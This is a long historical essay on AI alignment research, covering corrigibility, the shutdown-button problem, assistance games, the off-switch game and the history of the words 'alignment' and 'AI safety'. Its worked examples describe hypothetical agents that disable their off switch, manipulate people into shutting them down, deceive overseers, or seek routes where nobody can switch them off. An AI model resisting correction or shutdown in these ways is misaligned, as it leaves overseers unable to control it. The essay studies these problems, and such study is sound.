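In his proposal, the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. If people's extrapolated wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, the system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

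Yudkowsky did not turn these ideas into a method. He called the step that turns Fred's mind into Fred's improved wishes "something complicated". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, notes that he never settled how much agreement would be enough. He also wrote in the essay that it had gone out of date within two days, because he had confused the procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

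He thought choosing values was a life-or-death problem but not the hardest one. Keeping a well-specified goal stable while a system rewrote itself seemed to him relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hardest part was designing a framework for goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared arguing about values before solving this problem to planning the victory party before the revolution.

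### The agent and its off button

Yudkowsky also recalled in 2004 how he had come to his research problem. He first asked himself, "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" He then thought that a system maximising a fixed function won't let anyone tamper with that function, so he needed one that people could correct. This is unusually direct evidence that a catastrophic assumption led a researcher to a particular technical question, though it comes from his own memory.

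A formal treatment took another decade. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. MIRI had announced the paper in *New paper* (2014) as work by its Friendly AI research team with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. A corrigible system must at least tolerate its creators' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive them. It should repair any safety measure that breaks, or tell them about the failure. Any further systems it builds must also be corrigible.

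The paper was part of early "agent foundations" work, which studied idealised agents mathematically instead of testing programs. It considers a simple case in which an agent has a single shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A satisfactory agent would shut down when they press the button, would neither prevent nor cause them to press it, would build only machines that also obey the button, and would otherwise carry out its task.

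Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility from finishing the task, and there is a 30% chance the programmers will press the button first. The agent can disable the button or press it itself, and either action reduces its utility by 1. What it does depends on how much utility it gets from shutting down.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
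| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutting down is worth nothing, leaving the button alone yields 0.7 × 10 = 7. Disabling it guarantees 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 7 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, but pressing it yields 20 − 1 = 19, so the agent presses it. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something alarming to make the programmers press it.

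With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone whenever shutting down is worth between about 6.7 and 11.4. This margin comes entirely from the utility the agent loses by interfering. If that loss is 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by interfering, so its designers would need to set the value of shutting down more exactly.

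Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends the idea of an agent that wants to press its own shutdown button. If the agent escapes human control, it will turn itself off instead of hurting anyone, so the desire works as a tripwire. Goldstein recognises that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

Setting the value at 10 doesn't settle the matter, because circumstances change. If the agent learns halfway through that finishing is now worth 50, leaving the button alone yields 38 and disabling it yields 49. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a variation on Armstrong's proposal to adjust the value of shutting down continually. The agent receives its ordinary score for shutting down plus a correction:

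correction = (value it expects if nobody presses the button) − (shutdown score it expects if somebody does)

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a press. Unfortunately, it also has no incentive to keep the button working.

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can finish with the full 10 if the software ignores the shutdown button, while software that halts the machines takes slightly longer and leaves 9.99. The designers may have set a penalty of 1,000 for machines that keep running after a shutdown, but the correction cancels it, so the agent compares 10 with 9.99 and writes the software that ignores the button.

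The second flaw is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad outcomes. If a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, it expects 5 from simply watching. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected value if the button is not pressed becomes 10. The correction therefore gives it 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. In a more dangerous setting, an agent like this might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing outcome, so that people would shut it down.

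Soares and colleagues suspected that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events could solve the coin problem. They saw no easy way to stop an agent from neglecting its shutdown button, because an agent that cares only about its task until someone presses the button has no reason to maintain the button beforehand. If they told it to preserve the button above all else, it might use up resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

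They also rejected two simpler remedies. One was to penalise deception, but the agent would then search for a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. The other was to make the agent uncertain about what people want. They argued that an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Robotics researchers soon treated uncertainty more favourably in the "off-switch game".

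The arithmetic would be the same for a vacuum cleaner, but people who worked on vacuum cleaners didn't need it because their machines couldn't rewire a switch or talk the owner out of using the switch. Soares and colleagues accepted that making simple agents stop at the press of a button is straightforward. They said they had no plans to attach literal buttons to advanced agents, and used the button as a small model for studying correction in general.

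### Two identical strawberries

Giving an AI a more modest goal, another way to try to avoid disaster, may not work. Burden et al. recount Bostrom's discussion of a superintelligence that must make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. Once it has made them, it still can't be completely certain of its count, and counting again raises its confidence from, say, 99.99% to 99.999%. Because nothing else in its goal competes with that gain, it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

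By the mid-2010s, MIRI had come to see coherent extrapolated volition as too ambitious for a first system. AI was advancing quickly, through methods whose results were hard to analyse. MIRI's researchers began to pose the more modest problem of how to use an AI to produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive.

The example of making a matching pair of strawberries is useful because nobody needs one, so it raises no question about the good life or whose values should prevail. But the task requires abilities far beyond ordinary technology, since the system must control living matter cell by cell. The designers therefore have to get a very capable system to produce one particular result and then stop.

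This is a harder version of the planning researchers' side-effect problem, without most of the aids they had. The robot that asks about the carpet starts with a list of features it might disturb, but a system inventing new biology could disturb things nobody had thought to list. Banning every change would also prevent the system from making the strawberries.

MIRI wanted a solution as part of a larger plan to use a limited AI for a few very difficult tasks that would end the period in which somebody else's AI might destroy the world. Critics replied that such an AI would amount to a weapon, because whoever controlled it could impose their will on everyone else. Even if it performed only the task it was given, people would still have to settle who should choose that task.

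### Would a chess program guard its plug?

Many computer scientists doubted that real systems resemble the agents in these arguments. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project in Utrecht, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space. The program compares board positions, and its plug isn't part of any position, so even a very strong program would not act to protect the plug.

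Omohundro had claimed that his argument holds for any architecture, provided the system is powerful enough and acts in the world to achieve a goal. He expected such systems to become consistent maximisers over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove circular preferences like these before anyone exploits them.

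This explains why a system might become more consistent, but not what goals it would end up with. A perfectly consistent chess program can still have goals that concern only the board. Omohundro himself notes that a robot told to maximise the number in its internal win counter could simply increase the number without playing. The Utrecht objection therefore refutes the claim that even a chess machine is dangerous by default. It is much weaker against a system that makes plans about the physical world, including its own future in it. Many AI researchers hoped to build such a system.

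Burden et al. leave the matter open. Most modern learning programs maximise a reward or minimise an error during training. But people, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously maximise anything, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require it.

Critics also complained that nobody had tested the premises. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming technological "singularity" to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. consider such scepticism of the early writings reasonable, and describe the field's work before 2014 as largely theoretical.

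Bostrom had replied in 2003 that even a small probability of superintelligence deserved serious thought because the consequences would be so large. That argument still requires multiplying an enormous loss by a probability nobody has measured. Soares and colleagues gave a better reply, that people should learn how to correct such systems before building ones able to resist. This makes sense under a wide range of probabilities, especially when the research costs only a few salaries.

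They could also point to a small piece of evidence from a working system. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. This shows that a search process can satisfy a stated goal in a way its designers never considered. It is not evidence about whether a machine would defend itself, which researchers could begin to test directly only with the language models of the 2020s.

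### Who is missing from the model

Fred's diamond could have led to research on ordinary users. His mistake resembles that of the person who asks for tea without knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. Yudkowsky listed some sensible responses, such as advising Fred or letting him look inside the boxes. He also said that in everyday life a helper shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. But the essay soon moves on to what Fred would say about a superintelligence's code, and it never examines how a modest assistant should handle the boxes.

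The catastrophic framing also gave researchers little reason to experiment on the systems they had. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its system safe. In his view, the builders would have needed the right level of concern from the start. Someone who believes this will put little effort into improving current products. The shutdown paper contains six theorems and no experiments because, by its own account, the problem appears only in agents with far more autonomy than any that existed.

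The paper's model includes only programmers, who agree with one another and decide only whether to press the shutdown button. It doesn't cover how they would know when to press it. An office worker may take weeks to notice that her AI assistant has been filing invoices in the wrong place, and a working shutdown button doesn't help her until she notices.

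## How did different groups come to share the word alignment?

In early 2014, MIRI still called its subject "Friendly AI". Within a few years its researchers had switched to "alignment". Roboticists, machine learning researchers and some of the leading AI companies were using the word too, though they didn't all mean the same thing by it.

The phrase "value alignment" had appeared earlier in a more ordinary setting. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, applied it to the principal-agent problem, in which one party, such as an employer, delegates work to another whose interests differ, such as an employee. In their version, the employer was a computer user and the employee was a program that might not perceive the world in her terms. They asked what the user would need before she could trust the program, and proved that someone can always create those conditions.

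The New York Times' *If ‘All Models Are Wrong,’ Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?* (2021) claims that the "alignment problem" originated in economics. The claim has some basis, since the principal-agent problem comes from economics, but few researchers cited the 2002 paper. A researcher who writes as davidad gave a chronology of the term in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, where he counted 18 citations of the paper and couldn't tell whether it had influenced later usage.

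### Looking for a better name than Friendly AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, seems to have brought the word to the existential safety community. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled that in 2014 both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace the term "Friendly AI". Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began to use it in public.

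MIRI's drafts fit this dating. Bensinger found that its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. In an essay published that November, Russell warned that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", a line reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. Davidad thinks MIRI took the word from this essay, and the draft dates don't rule that out. When asked at a later event, Russell said he hadn't coined the name, but he could still have suggested it to MIRI.

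According to Bensinger, it gradually became clear that the two sides had understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell took it to mean giving an AI good goals that defer to people, while MIRI took it to mean getting good results from a powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, which might include limiting its abilities or keeping it in a sealed "box". MIRI had also dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" so that people wouldn't think teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

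Bensinger asked readers to treat his history with caution. He had based it on a brief talk with Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who skimmed it, said it didn't quite match his own recollections.

The documents support only part of this account. MIRI's agenda of December 2014 called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". That definition is about goals, so it sounds closer to Russell's meaning than to the one Bensinger attributes to MIRI. By January 2017 at the latest, a page by Yudkowsky defined alignment in terms of good outcomes. So the two sides differed by then, but they may have been closer when they settled on the word.

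### Apples, oranges and the neighbour

Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, supplied a third meaning. He had called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "AI alignment" at the suggestion of Bensinger and others at MIRI. In his definition, which became known as "intent alignment", an AI is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. If an assistant buys its owner apples because it believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted and was mistaken only about her tastes.

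Extending his example can separate the three meanings. The owner wants oranges, and three different assistants shop for her. Would each count as aligned?

| What the assistant does | Russell | MIRI | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to please her, wrongly thinks she likes apples, and buys apples | Yes, if it had no good way to ask | No | Yes |
| Takes the neighbour's oranges, because she wants it to | No | No | Yes |
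| Cares nothing for her, but can order only from a shop that sells oranges and nothing else | No | Yes | No |

In Christiano's sense, alignment depends on what the assistant is trying to do and for whom, so the assistant that commits the theft counts as aligned. Russell's sense covers more people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper that turned his version into a formal definition, has the machine align its values with those of the humans in its environment, including the neighbour. In MIRI's broad sense, alignment depends on the outcome, so the indifferent assistant counts as aligned because the shop leaves it no way to go wrong.

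MIRI was thinking of systems far more powerful than a shopping assistant, and it didn't always use the broad meaning. In a July 2016 agenda, it used "aligned" as short for "aligned with the interests of the operators", and the theft might count as aligned under that definition.

The meanings also differ in whether they include everyday systems. MIRI's 2014 definition covered only machines smarter than people. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, Russell gave two reasons to work on value alignment. Very capable machines with the wrong values might end the human species, and domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. He called the second reason "much more immediate". Russell (2017) repeated it in slides for a conference, adding that companies would have strong economic incentives to solve the problem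 even for "subintelligent" systems. A researcher who taught a robot when its owner wants coffee was therefore working on alignment in Russell's sense.

### Did alignment ever mean preventing extinction?

Some members of the existential safety community came to feel that others had taken their word and weakened it. In one online exchange, a writer said the goal of alignment is for AI not to kill everyone, and Christiano replied that the word had never meant that. Russell wanted to match a machine's objectives to human values, MIRI's first definition referred to beneficial goals, and Bostrom's control problem was how a project could get its AI to do what the project wanted. An AI that quietly emptied its owner's bank account would fail by all three standards, even if it killed no one.

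The writer conceded that Bostrom's definition covered more than extinction, but pointed out that the surrounding discussion was plainly about existential risk, as was most talk of alignment on the community's forums. He also complained that AI companies were applying the word to work that only made their products more useful, such as getting a language model to understand and follow instructions. Christiano split that example, counting work that helps a model understand an instruction as improving its capabilities, and work that gets it to follow an instruction it already understands as alignment.

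*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* raises the same concern that the word "alignment" is being diluted. It favors the term over "safety", but says it is "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and may soon need replacing.

Christiano has the stronger argument about definitions. But the complaint was partly about why people had cared about the problem, which a definition doesn't have to include. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a 2026 post by the AI researcher David Krueger, the word originally referred to the technical problem of making an AI that people could safely trust with power. People soon also used it for the community that worked on this problem and for the larger aim of keeping AI from destroying humanity. Someone who joined that community could well remember "alignment" as being about extinction, even though no founding document defined it that way.

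Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's definition of alignment, which covers everything that helps advanced AI turn out well. Under that definition, research on fairness might count, and so might making an AI better at predicting the world. He thought this invited endless argument over what the word included. MIRI, by contrast, worried that if researchers adopted a narrow definition, they might perfect something that turned out to have little to do with whether the future went well.

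Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, thought that Christiano's definition also influenced which problems people paid attention to. It left out protecting human values from manipulation by other AIs, for instance, and Christiano had originally said that many of the omitted problems were "much less urgent". Dai felt that just using the word in Christiano's sense meant agreeing with his priorities. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to imply a ranking of research, and said he shouldn't have put it that way.

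This is about as close as the participants came to discussing framing directly, and they worried about its effects. But Christiano also said that essentially all of MIRI's research fitted his narrower definition. If he was right, the choice between definitions made little difference to what MIRI worked on.

### How "AI safety" grew and shrank

The term "AI safety" has had a similar history. David Krueger, a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, published a two-part account of both terms in 2026. In his view, people worried about existential risk adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable. The term also covered uncontroversial work, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives Amodei and colleagues' paper, with its office-cleaning robot, as an example.

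Krueger is right that the term became respectable at about that time. Brian Christian, who was then researching a book on the subject, recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* that people at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, got puzzled looks when they said they worked on safety. A year later, the conference held a day-long workshop on safety and the topic seemed normal.

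But the everyday meaning was older than Krueger's account might suggest, and other researchers were already working on the subject when the existential safety community took it up. The 2002 paper on value alignment came from a symposium called "Safe Learning Agents", and AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* also lists papers on a driver's aid for cars and on mission-critical systems.

Krueger's claim about motive is harder to check. Amodei and colleagues said they avoided extreme scenarios because of the risk of imprecise speculation, but they could also have wanted respectability. There is some evidence from the time that people chose names with respectability in mind, but it concerns "alignment" rather than "AI safety". In an online discussion of Russell's 2014 essay, one reader advised MIRI to present its work as a "goal alignment problem", separate from the fate of humanity. Companies with self-modifying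 stock-trading programs would then take an interest, because they'd want the programs to go on making money. The reader called this "just a branding suggestion". In 2023 Krueger had already described "AI safety" as a bid for mainstream acceptance, so he didn't invent the explanation in 2026, but his earlier statement isn't independent evidence for it.

After the term "AI safety" caught on, the people who had promoted it could no longer count on it to mean existential risk, and some began to say "AI existential safety" instead. Krueger recalls that his fellow research director at the institute, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

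The narrower meaning has problems too. In a reply to *Don't call it AI alignment*, one reader asked whether people would call an AI "safe" if it could never conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year.

Krueger thought that by 2026 many people were again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety. One researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thought the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

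Meanwhile, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When he announced the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security.

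Krueger blames the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry for treating "AI safety" as a left-wing cause. He adds that early safety work on language models had made this easier by concentrating on racial and gender bias. His explanation fits Lutnick's complaint well, but it applies less obviously to Britain, which had a Labour government. Still, the British government also took care to leave bias out of its announcement. If Krueger is also right about 2015, the breadth that had once made the term respectable had become a reason to drop it.

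### One name for several problems

"Alignment" spread further than "Friendly AI" had. According to Davidad's chronology in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the word appeared in the titles of a newsletter and an online forum in 2018 and of Christian's book, *The Alignment Problem*, in 2020. OpenAI had an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on alignment. Davidad traces almost every current use of "AI alignment" at least partly to MIRI. Russell moved away from the word, and by 2019 he was writing about "the problem of control", which is close to the name that he and MIRI had both disliked.

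The shared word gave people with different worries a common topic. MIRI's website hosts slides in which Russell presents value alignment as learning what someone values by watching their behavior, which is much closer to the coffee-making robot than to the paperclip factory. Christian set out to write about both long-term safety and the ethics of present-day systems because in 2016 he saw the two communities "really colliding", and he could put both subjects under one title. The shared word was only part of the reason the communities met, since machine learning was advancing quickly and both had more real systems to worry about.

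The word also let people agree without noticing that they had different problems in mind. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* lists six problems called alignment, including preventing an AI takeover, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, and getting a system to solve problems as its user specified them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not loving humanity. A person could accept that definition without having an opinion on what a superintelligence should want.

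The "value" in "value alignment" caused a separate confusion. When the magazine editor Nathan Gardels asked Russell whose values an AI should follow, Russell replied that he wasn't proposing to install any set of moral values. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell meant "value" in the economist's sense of how much someone wants a thing, whether a pizza or paradise. Russell now prefers the word "preferences".

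But changing the word doesn't settle whose preferences should take priority when they conflict, and Russell accepts that trade-offs will be necessary. For this reason, LaCroix (2026) returns to the principal-agent problem in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it.

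When a company says that its model is well aligned, a listener may take this to mean that the model follows instructions, has good values or won't cause a catastrophe. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger adds that the company usually means only that the model *seems* aligned to its developers, who have no reliable way to check. He thinks all the confusions he lists make the situation look better than it is.

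Confusion over the word can also make minor faults seem dangerous. Another reply to *Don't call it AI alignment* points out that an image generator that draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers is also "misaligned", which might alarm someone who has met the word only in stories about extinction.

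## How did robotics researchers turn alignment into learning what a person wants?

Before Russell and MIRI settled on a name for the problem, computer scientists were already building assistants that had to guess what their users wanted. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that can see everything its user does but not her goal. At the start of each task, she picks a goal from a known list, such as the dishes she might cook. The program estimates from her actions how likely each goal is, then takes the step expected to save her the most effort.

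They tested it on 12 graduate students in computer science. In one game, a student had to fetch wood, food or gold across a grid of 49 squares, opening a door to leave each square. After every move the assistant opened one door, and the student could walk through it or open another. Two versions of the assistant saved the students an average of 51% and 55% of the actions that an efficient player working alone would have needed. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. In a second game, with eight recipes, the two versions saved 54% and 64%.

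The kitchen assistant could fetch, mix and bake ingredients, but Fern and colleagues didn't let it pour them into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. This ban was enough because most other wrong guesses only made the student take a few extra actions.

Roboticists met a similar problem when a person and a robot shared control of a machine. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) notes that many earlier systems guessed the person's most likely goal and then helped her towards it. When the guess was wrong, they helped with the wrong goal. The alternative was to plan while the goal was still uncertain, as Fern and colleagues had done in research that the paper places "outside of robotics".

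### A cup of coffee and an off switch

Russell connected this sort of chore to human extinction. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Omohundro had made the same argument about a chess-playing robot. Russell used a task people might really ask a domestic robot to do, apparently to join the everyday and catastrophic framings. In his slides, Russell (2017) put the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" right after a passage in which Turing imagined controlling machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. The 2016 article also has a commercial example. If one badly designed robot cooks the family cat because it fails to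 see that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value, nobody will buy domestic robots any more.

Using a familiar errand as the example makes the argument easy to follow without making its conclusion more likely. An ordinary coffee machine, like the chess program, can't make plans about being unplugged.

Russell proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. In later slides, Russell (2019) applied this to the coffee. A request for coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed, other things being equal. The robot doesn't need to know what she thinks of the vase as long as it leaves the vase alone. Leaving things alone is usually safe, because people have already arranged the world more or less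 as they like it.

### Paperclips, staples and the value of showing off

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all then at Berkeley, turned these ideas into a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call such a model an assistance game. Its two players are a person and a robot.

- The world is in some state *s*. The person takes an action *a*ᴴ and the robot an action *a*ᴿ, and together these determine how likely each next state is.
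- A parameter θ represents what the person wants. She knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both know how likely each value of θ was at the start.
- Both players see the state and each other's actions.
- After each round, both receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). They try to make the expected total as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less if the designer so chooses.

The robot's reward depends on θ, which only the person knows, so the robot gains by learning about θ and the person gains by teaching the robot. Nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

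An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, has the robot watch someone and infer the reward that would explain her behaviour. A robot that simply adopted the reward it inferred from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that such a robot might watch a person's morning routine and then wash its own face. In an assistance game, the robot would make the person coffee while she washed her face.

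That mistake is easy to fix, but the older method also assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an example to show why she shouldn't. The person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If instead she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

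In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between roughly 0.45 and 0.55 (41/92 and 51/92). Someone who wanted the best result from her own turn alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. A good teacher therefore performs the task slightly worse than she could, and a robot that assumes she is aiming for the best result from her own turn will misread what she wants.

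The Berkeley group also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, using programs as demonstrators. An ordinary demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. A demonstrator designed to teach also visited the other good places, and the robot estimated the reward better on every measure.

Fern and colleagues' model is close to a special case of this one. The main difference is that it treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits, so it cannot represent a user who changes her behaviour to help the assistant understand her.

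### When is it worth waiting for permission?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same approach to study a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action whose value only the person knows. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

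Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, she'll allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is the best of the three options, so the robot benefits from leaving the off switch working.

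Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*.

The robot should still wait as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth −1, so the robot does better by switching itself off.

Her mistakes matter much more when the robot is confident. The table keeps the same payoffs and varies only the robot's estimate of how likely the action is to be good.

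| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If she never makes mistakes, the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and vanishes when it is certain. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the advantage disappears at a confidence of about 95%, and above that the robot does better to ignore her. In the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues studied, designers had to choose a value for being switched off. Here the robot's uncertainty serves the same purpose, but only while the robot remains uncertain.

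Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot should sometimes ignore a person. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, they wrote, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also warned designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. This problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

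In their model, human errors become rarer as the stakes rise, instead of staying at a fixed 10%. They assumed that a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β set to 10, she would wrongly stop the +10 action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the −20 action 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. If the bad action were worth −200 instead, she would almost never allow it.

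That is reasonable for spilled coffee, where a bigger mess is easier to notice. It fits the catastrophic framing poorly, because the most harmful plan of a very capable system might also be one its overseer can't understand. Theorists are still working on how to represent a person's mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier model that treats an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility.

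Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could learn her wishes some other way, it might disable the switch first, find out what she wanted, and only then decide whether to act.

### A minus sign in the wrong place

The robot in the table can be wrong even when it is 99% confident. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) worked out what happens if the robot's programmers have made a mistake. MIRI, where Carey was an assistant research fellow, presented the paper as a response to the off-switch game.

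In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of robots, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants, so nothing she says can change its choice.

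With a faulty robot, the bad case occurs 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. That is more than the person can gain even if everything else goes perfectly. An off switch doesn't help if the robot merely takes it into account, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason.

Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the robot to obey the switch. The person can now order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can find a route on which nobody can switch it off will take that route. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown brought back problems that Soares and colleagues had already found.

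Carey wanted a shutdown module that was small and simple enough for people to verify and would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module. He didn't reject assistance games, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within them.

In reply, a contributor to the LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* wrote that, as far as they knew, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had never believed that their model solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The contributor added that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. *The Off-Switch Game* had listed wrong models as a subject for future research.

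Hadfield-Menell's account to Filan is closer still to Carey's view. In a related study, his group had hidden some of what a person cared about from a simulated robot. When the robot weighed her orders against its own estimate of her wishes, it could be "confidently wrong" and might disobey her first order. He concluded that if designers doubt they have identified everything relevant, the robot should simply obey, at least for a long initial period. He thought a self-driving car might be different, because its designers know fairly well what matters and a distracted passenger may decide badly.

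This rule is sensible, but applying it requires designers to judge what they have missed. Carey's argument is strongest here, because the program that calculates the robot's uncertainty may itself be broken, so that uncertainty can't be the final safeguard.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that the result can also fail without any programming error. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. A different action might be worth +1, so the robot does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose that action in the next. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because an order to shut down then means she really wants the robot off.

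Asking also takes up her time. A robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion will be safe but useless. A sensible assistant has to act without permission in small matters, even though this technically breaks the rule that it should always give her a chance to stop it. This is obviously the right compromise in a kitchen. Whether it is right for a more powerful system depends on how well the system can tell which matters are small.

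### Soup or salad

People often act in ways that help others understand what they want. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this habit into an assistance game, using models of teaching from cognitive science. In their game, a person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot takes this into account when it interprets her actions.

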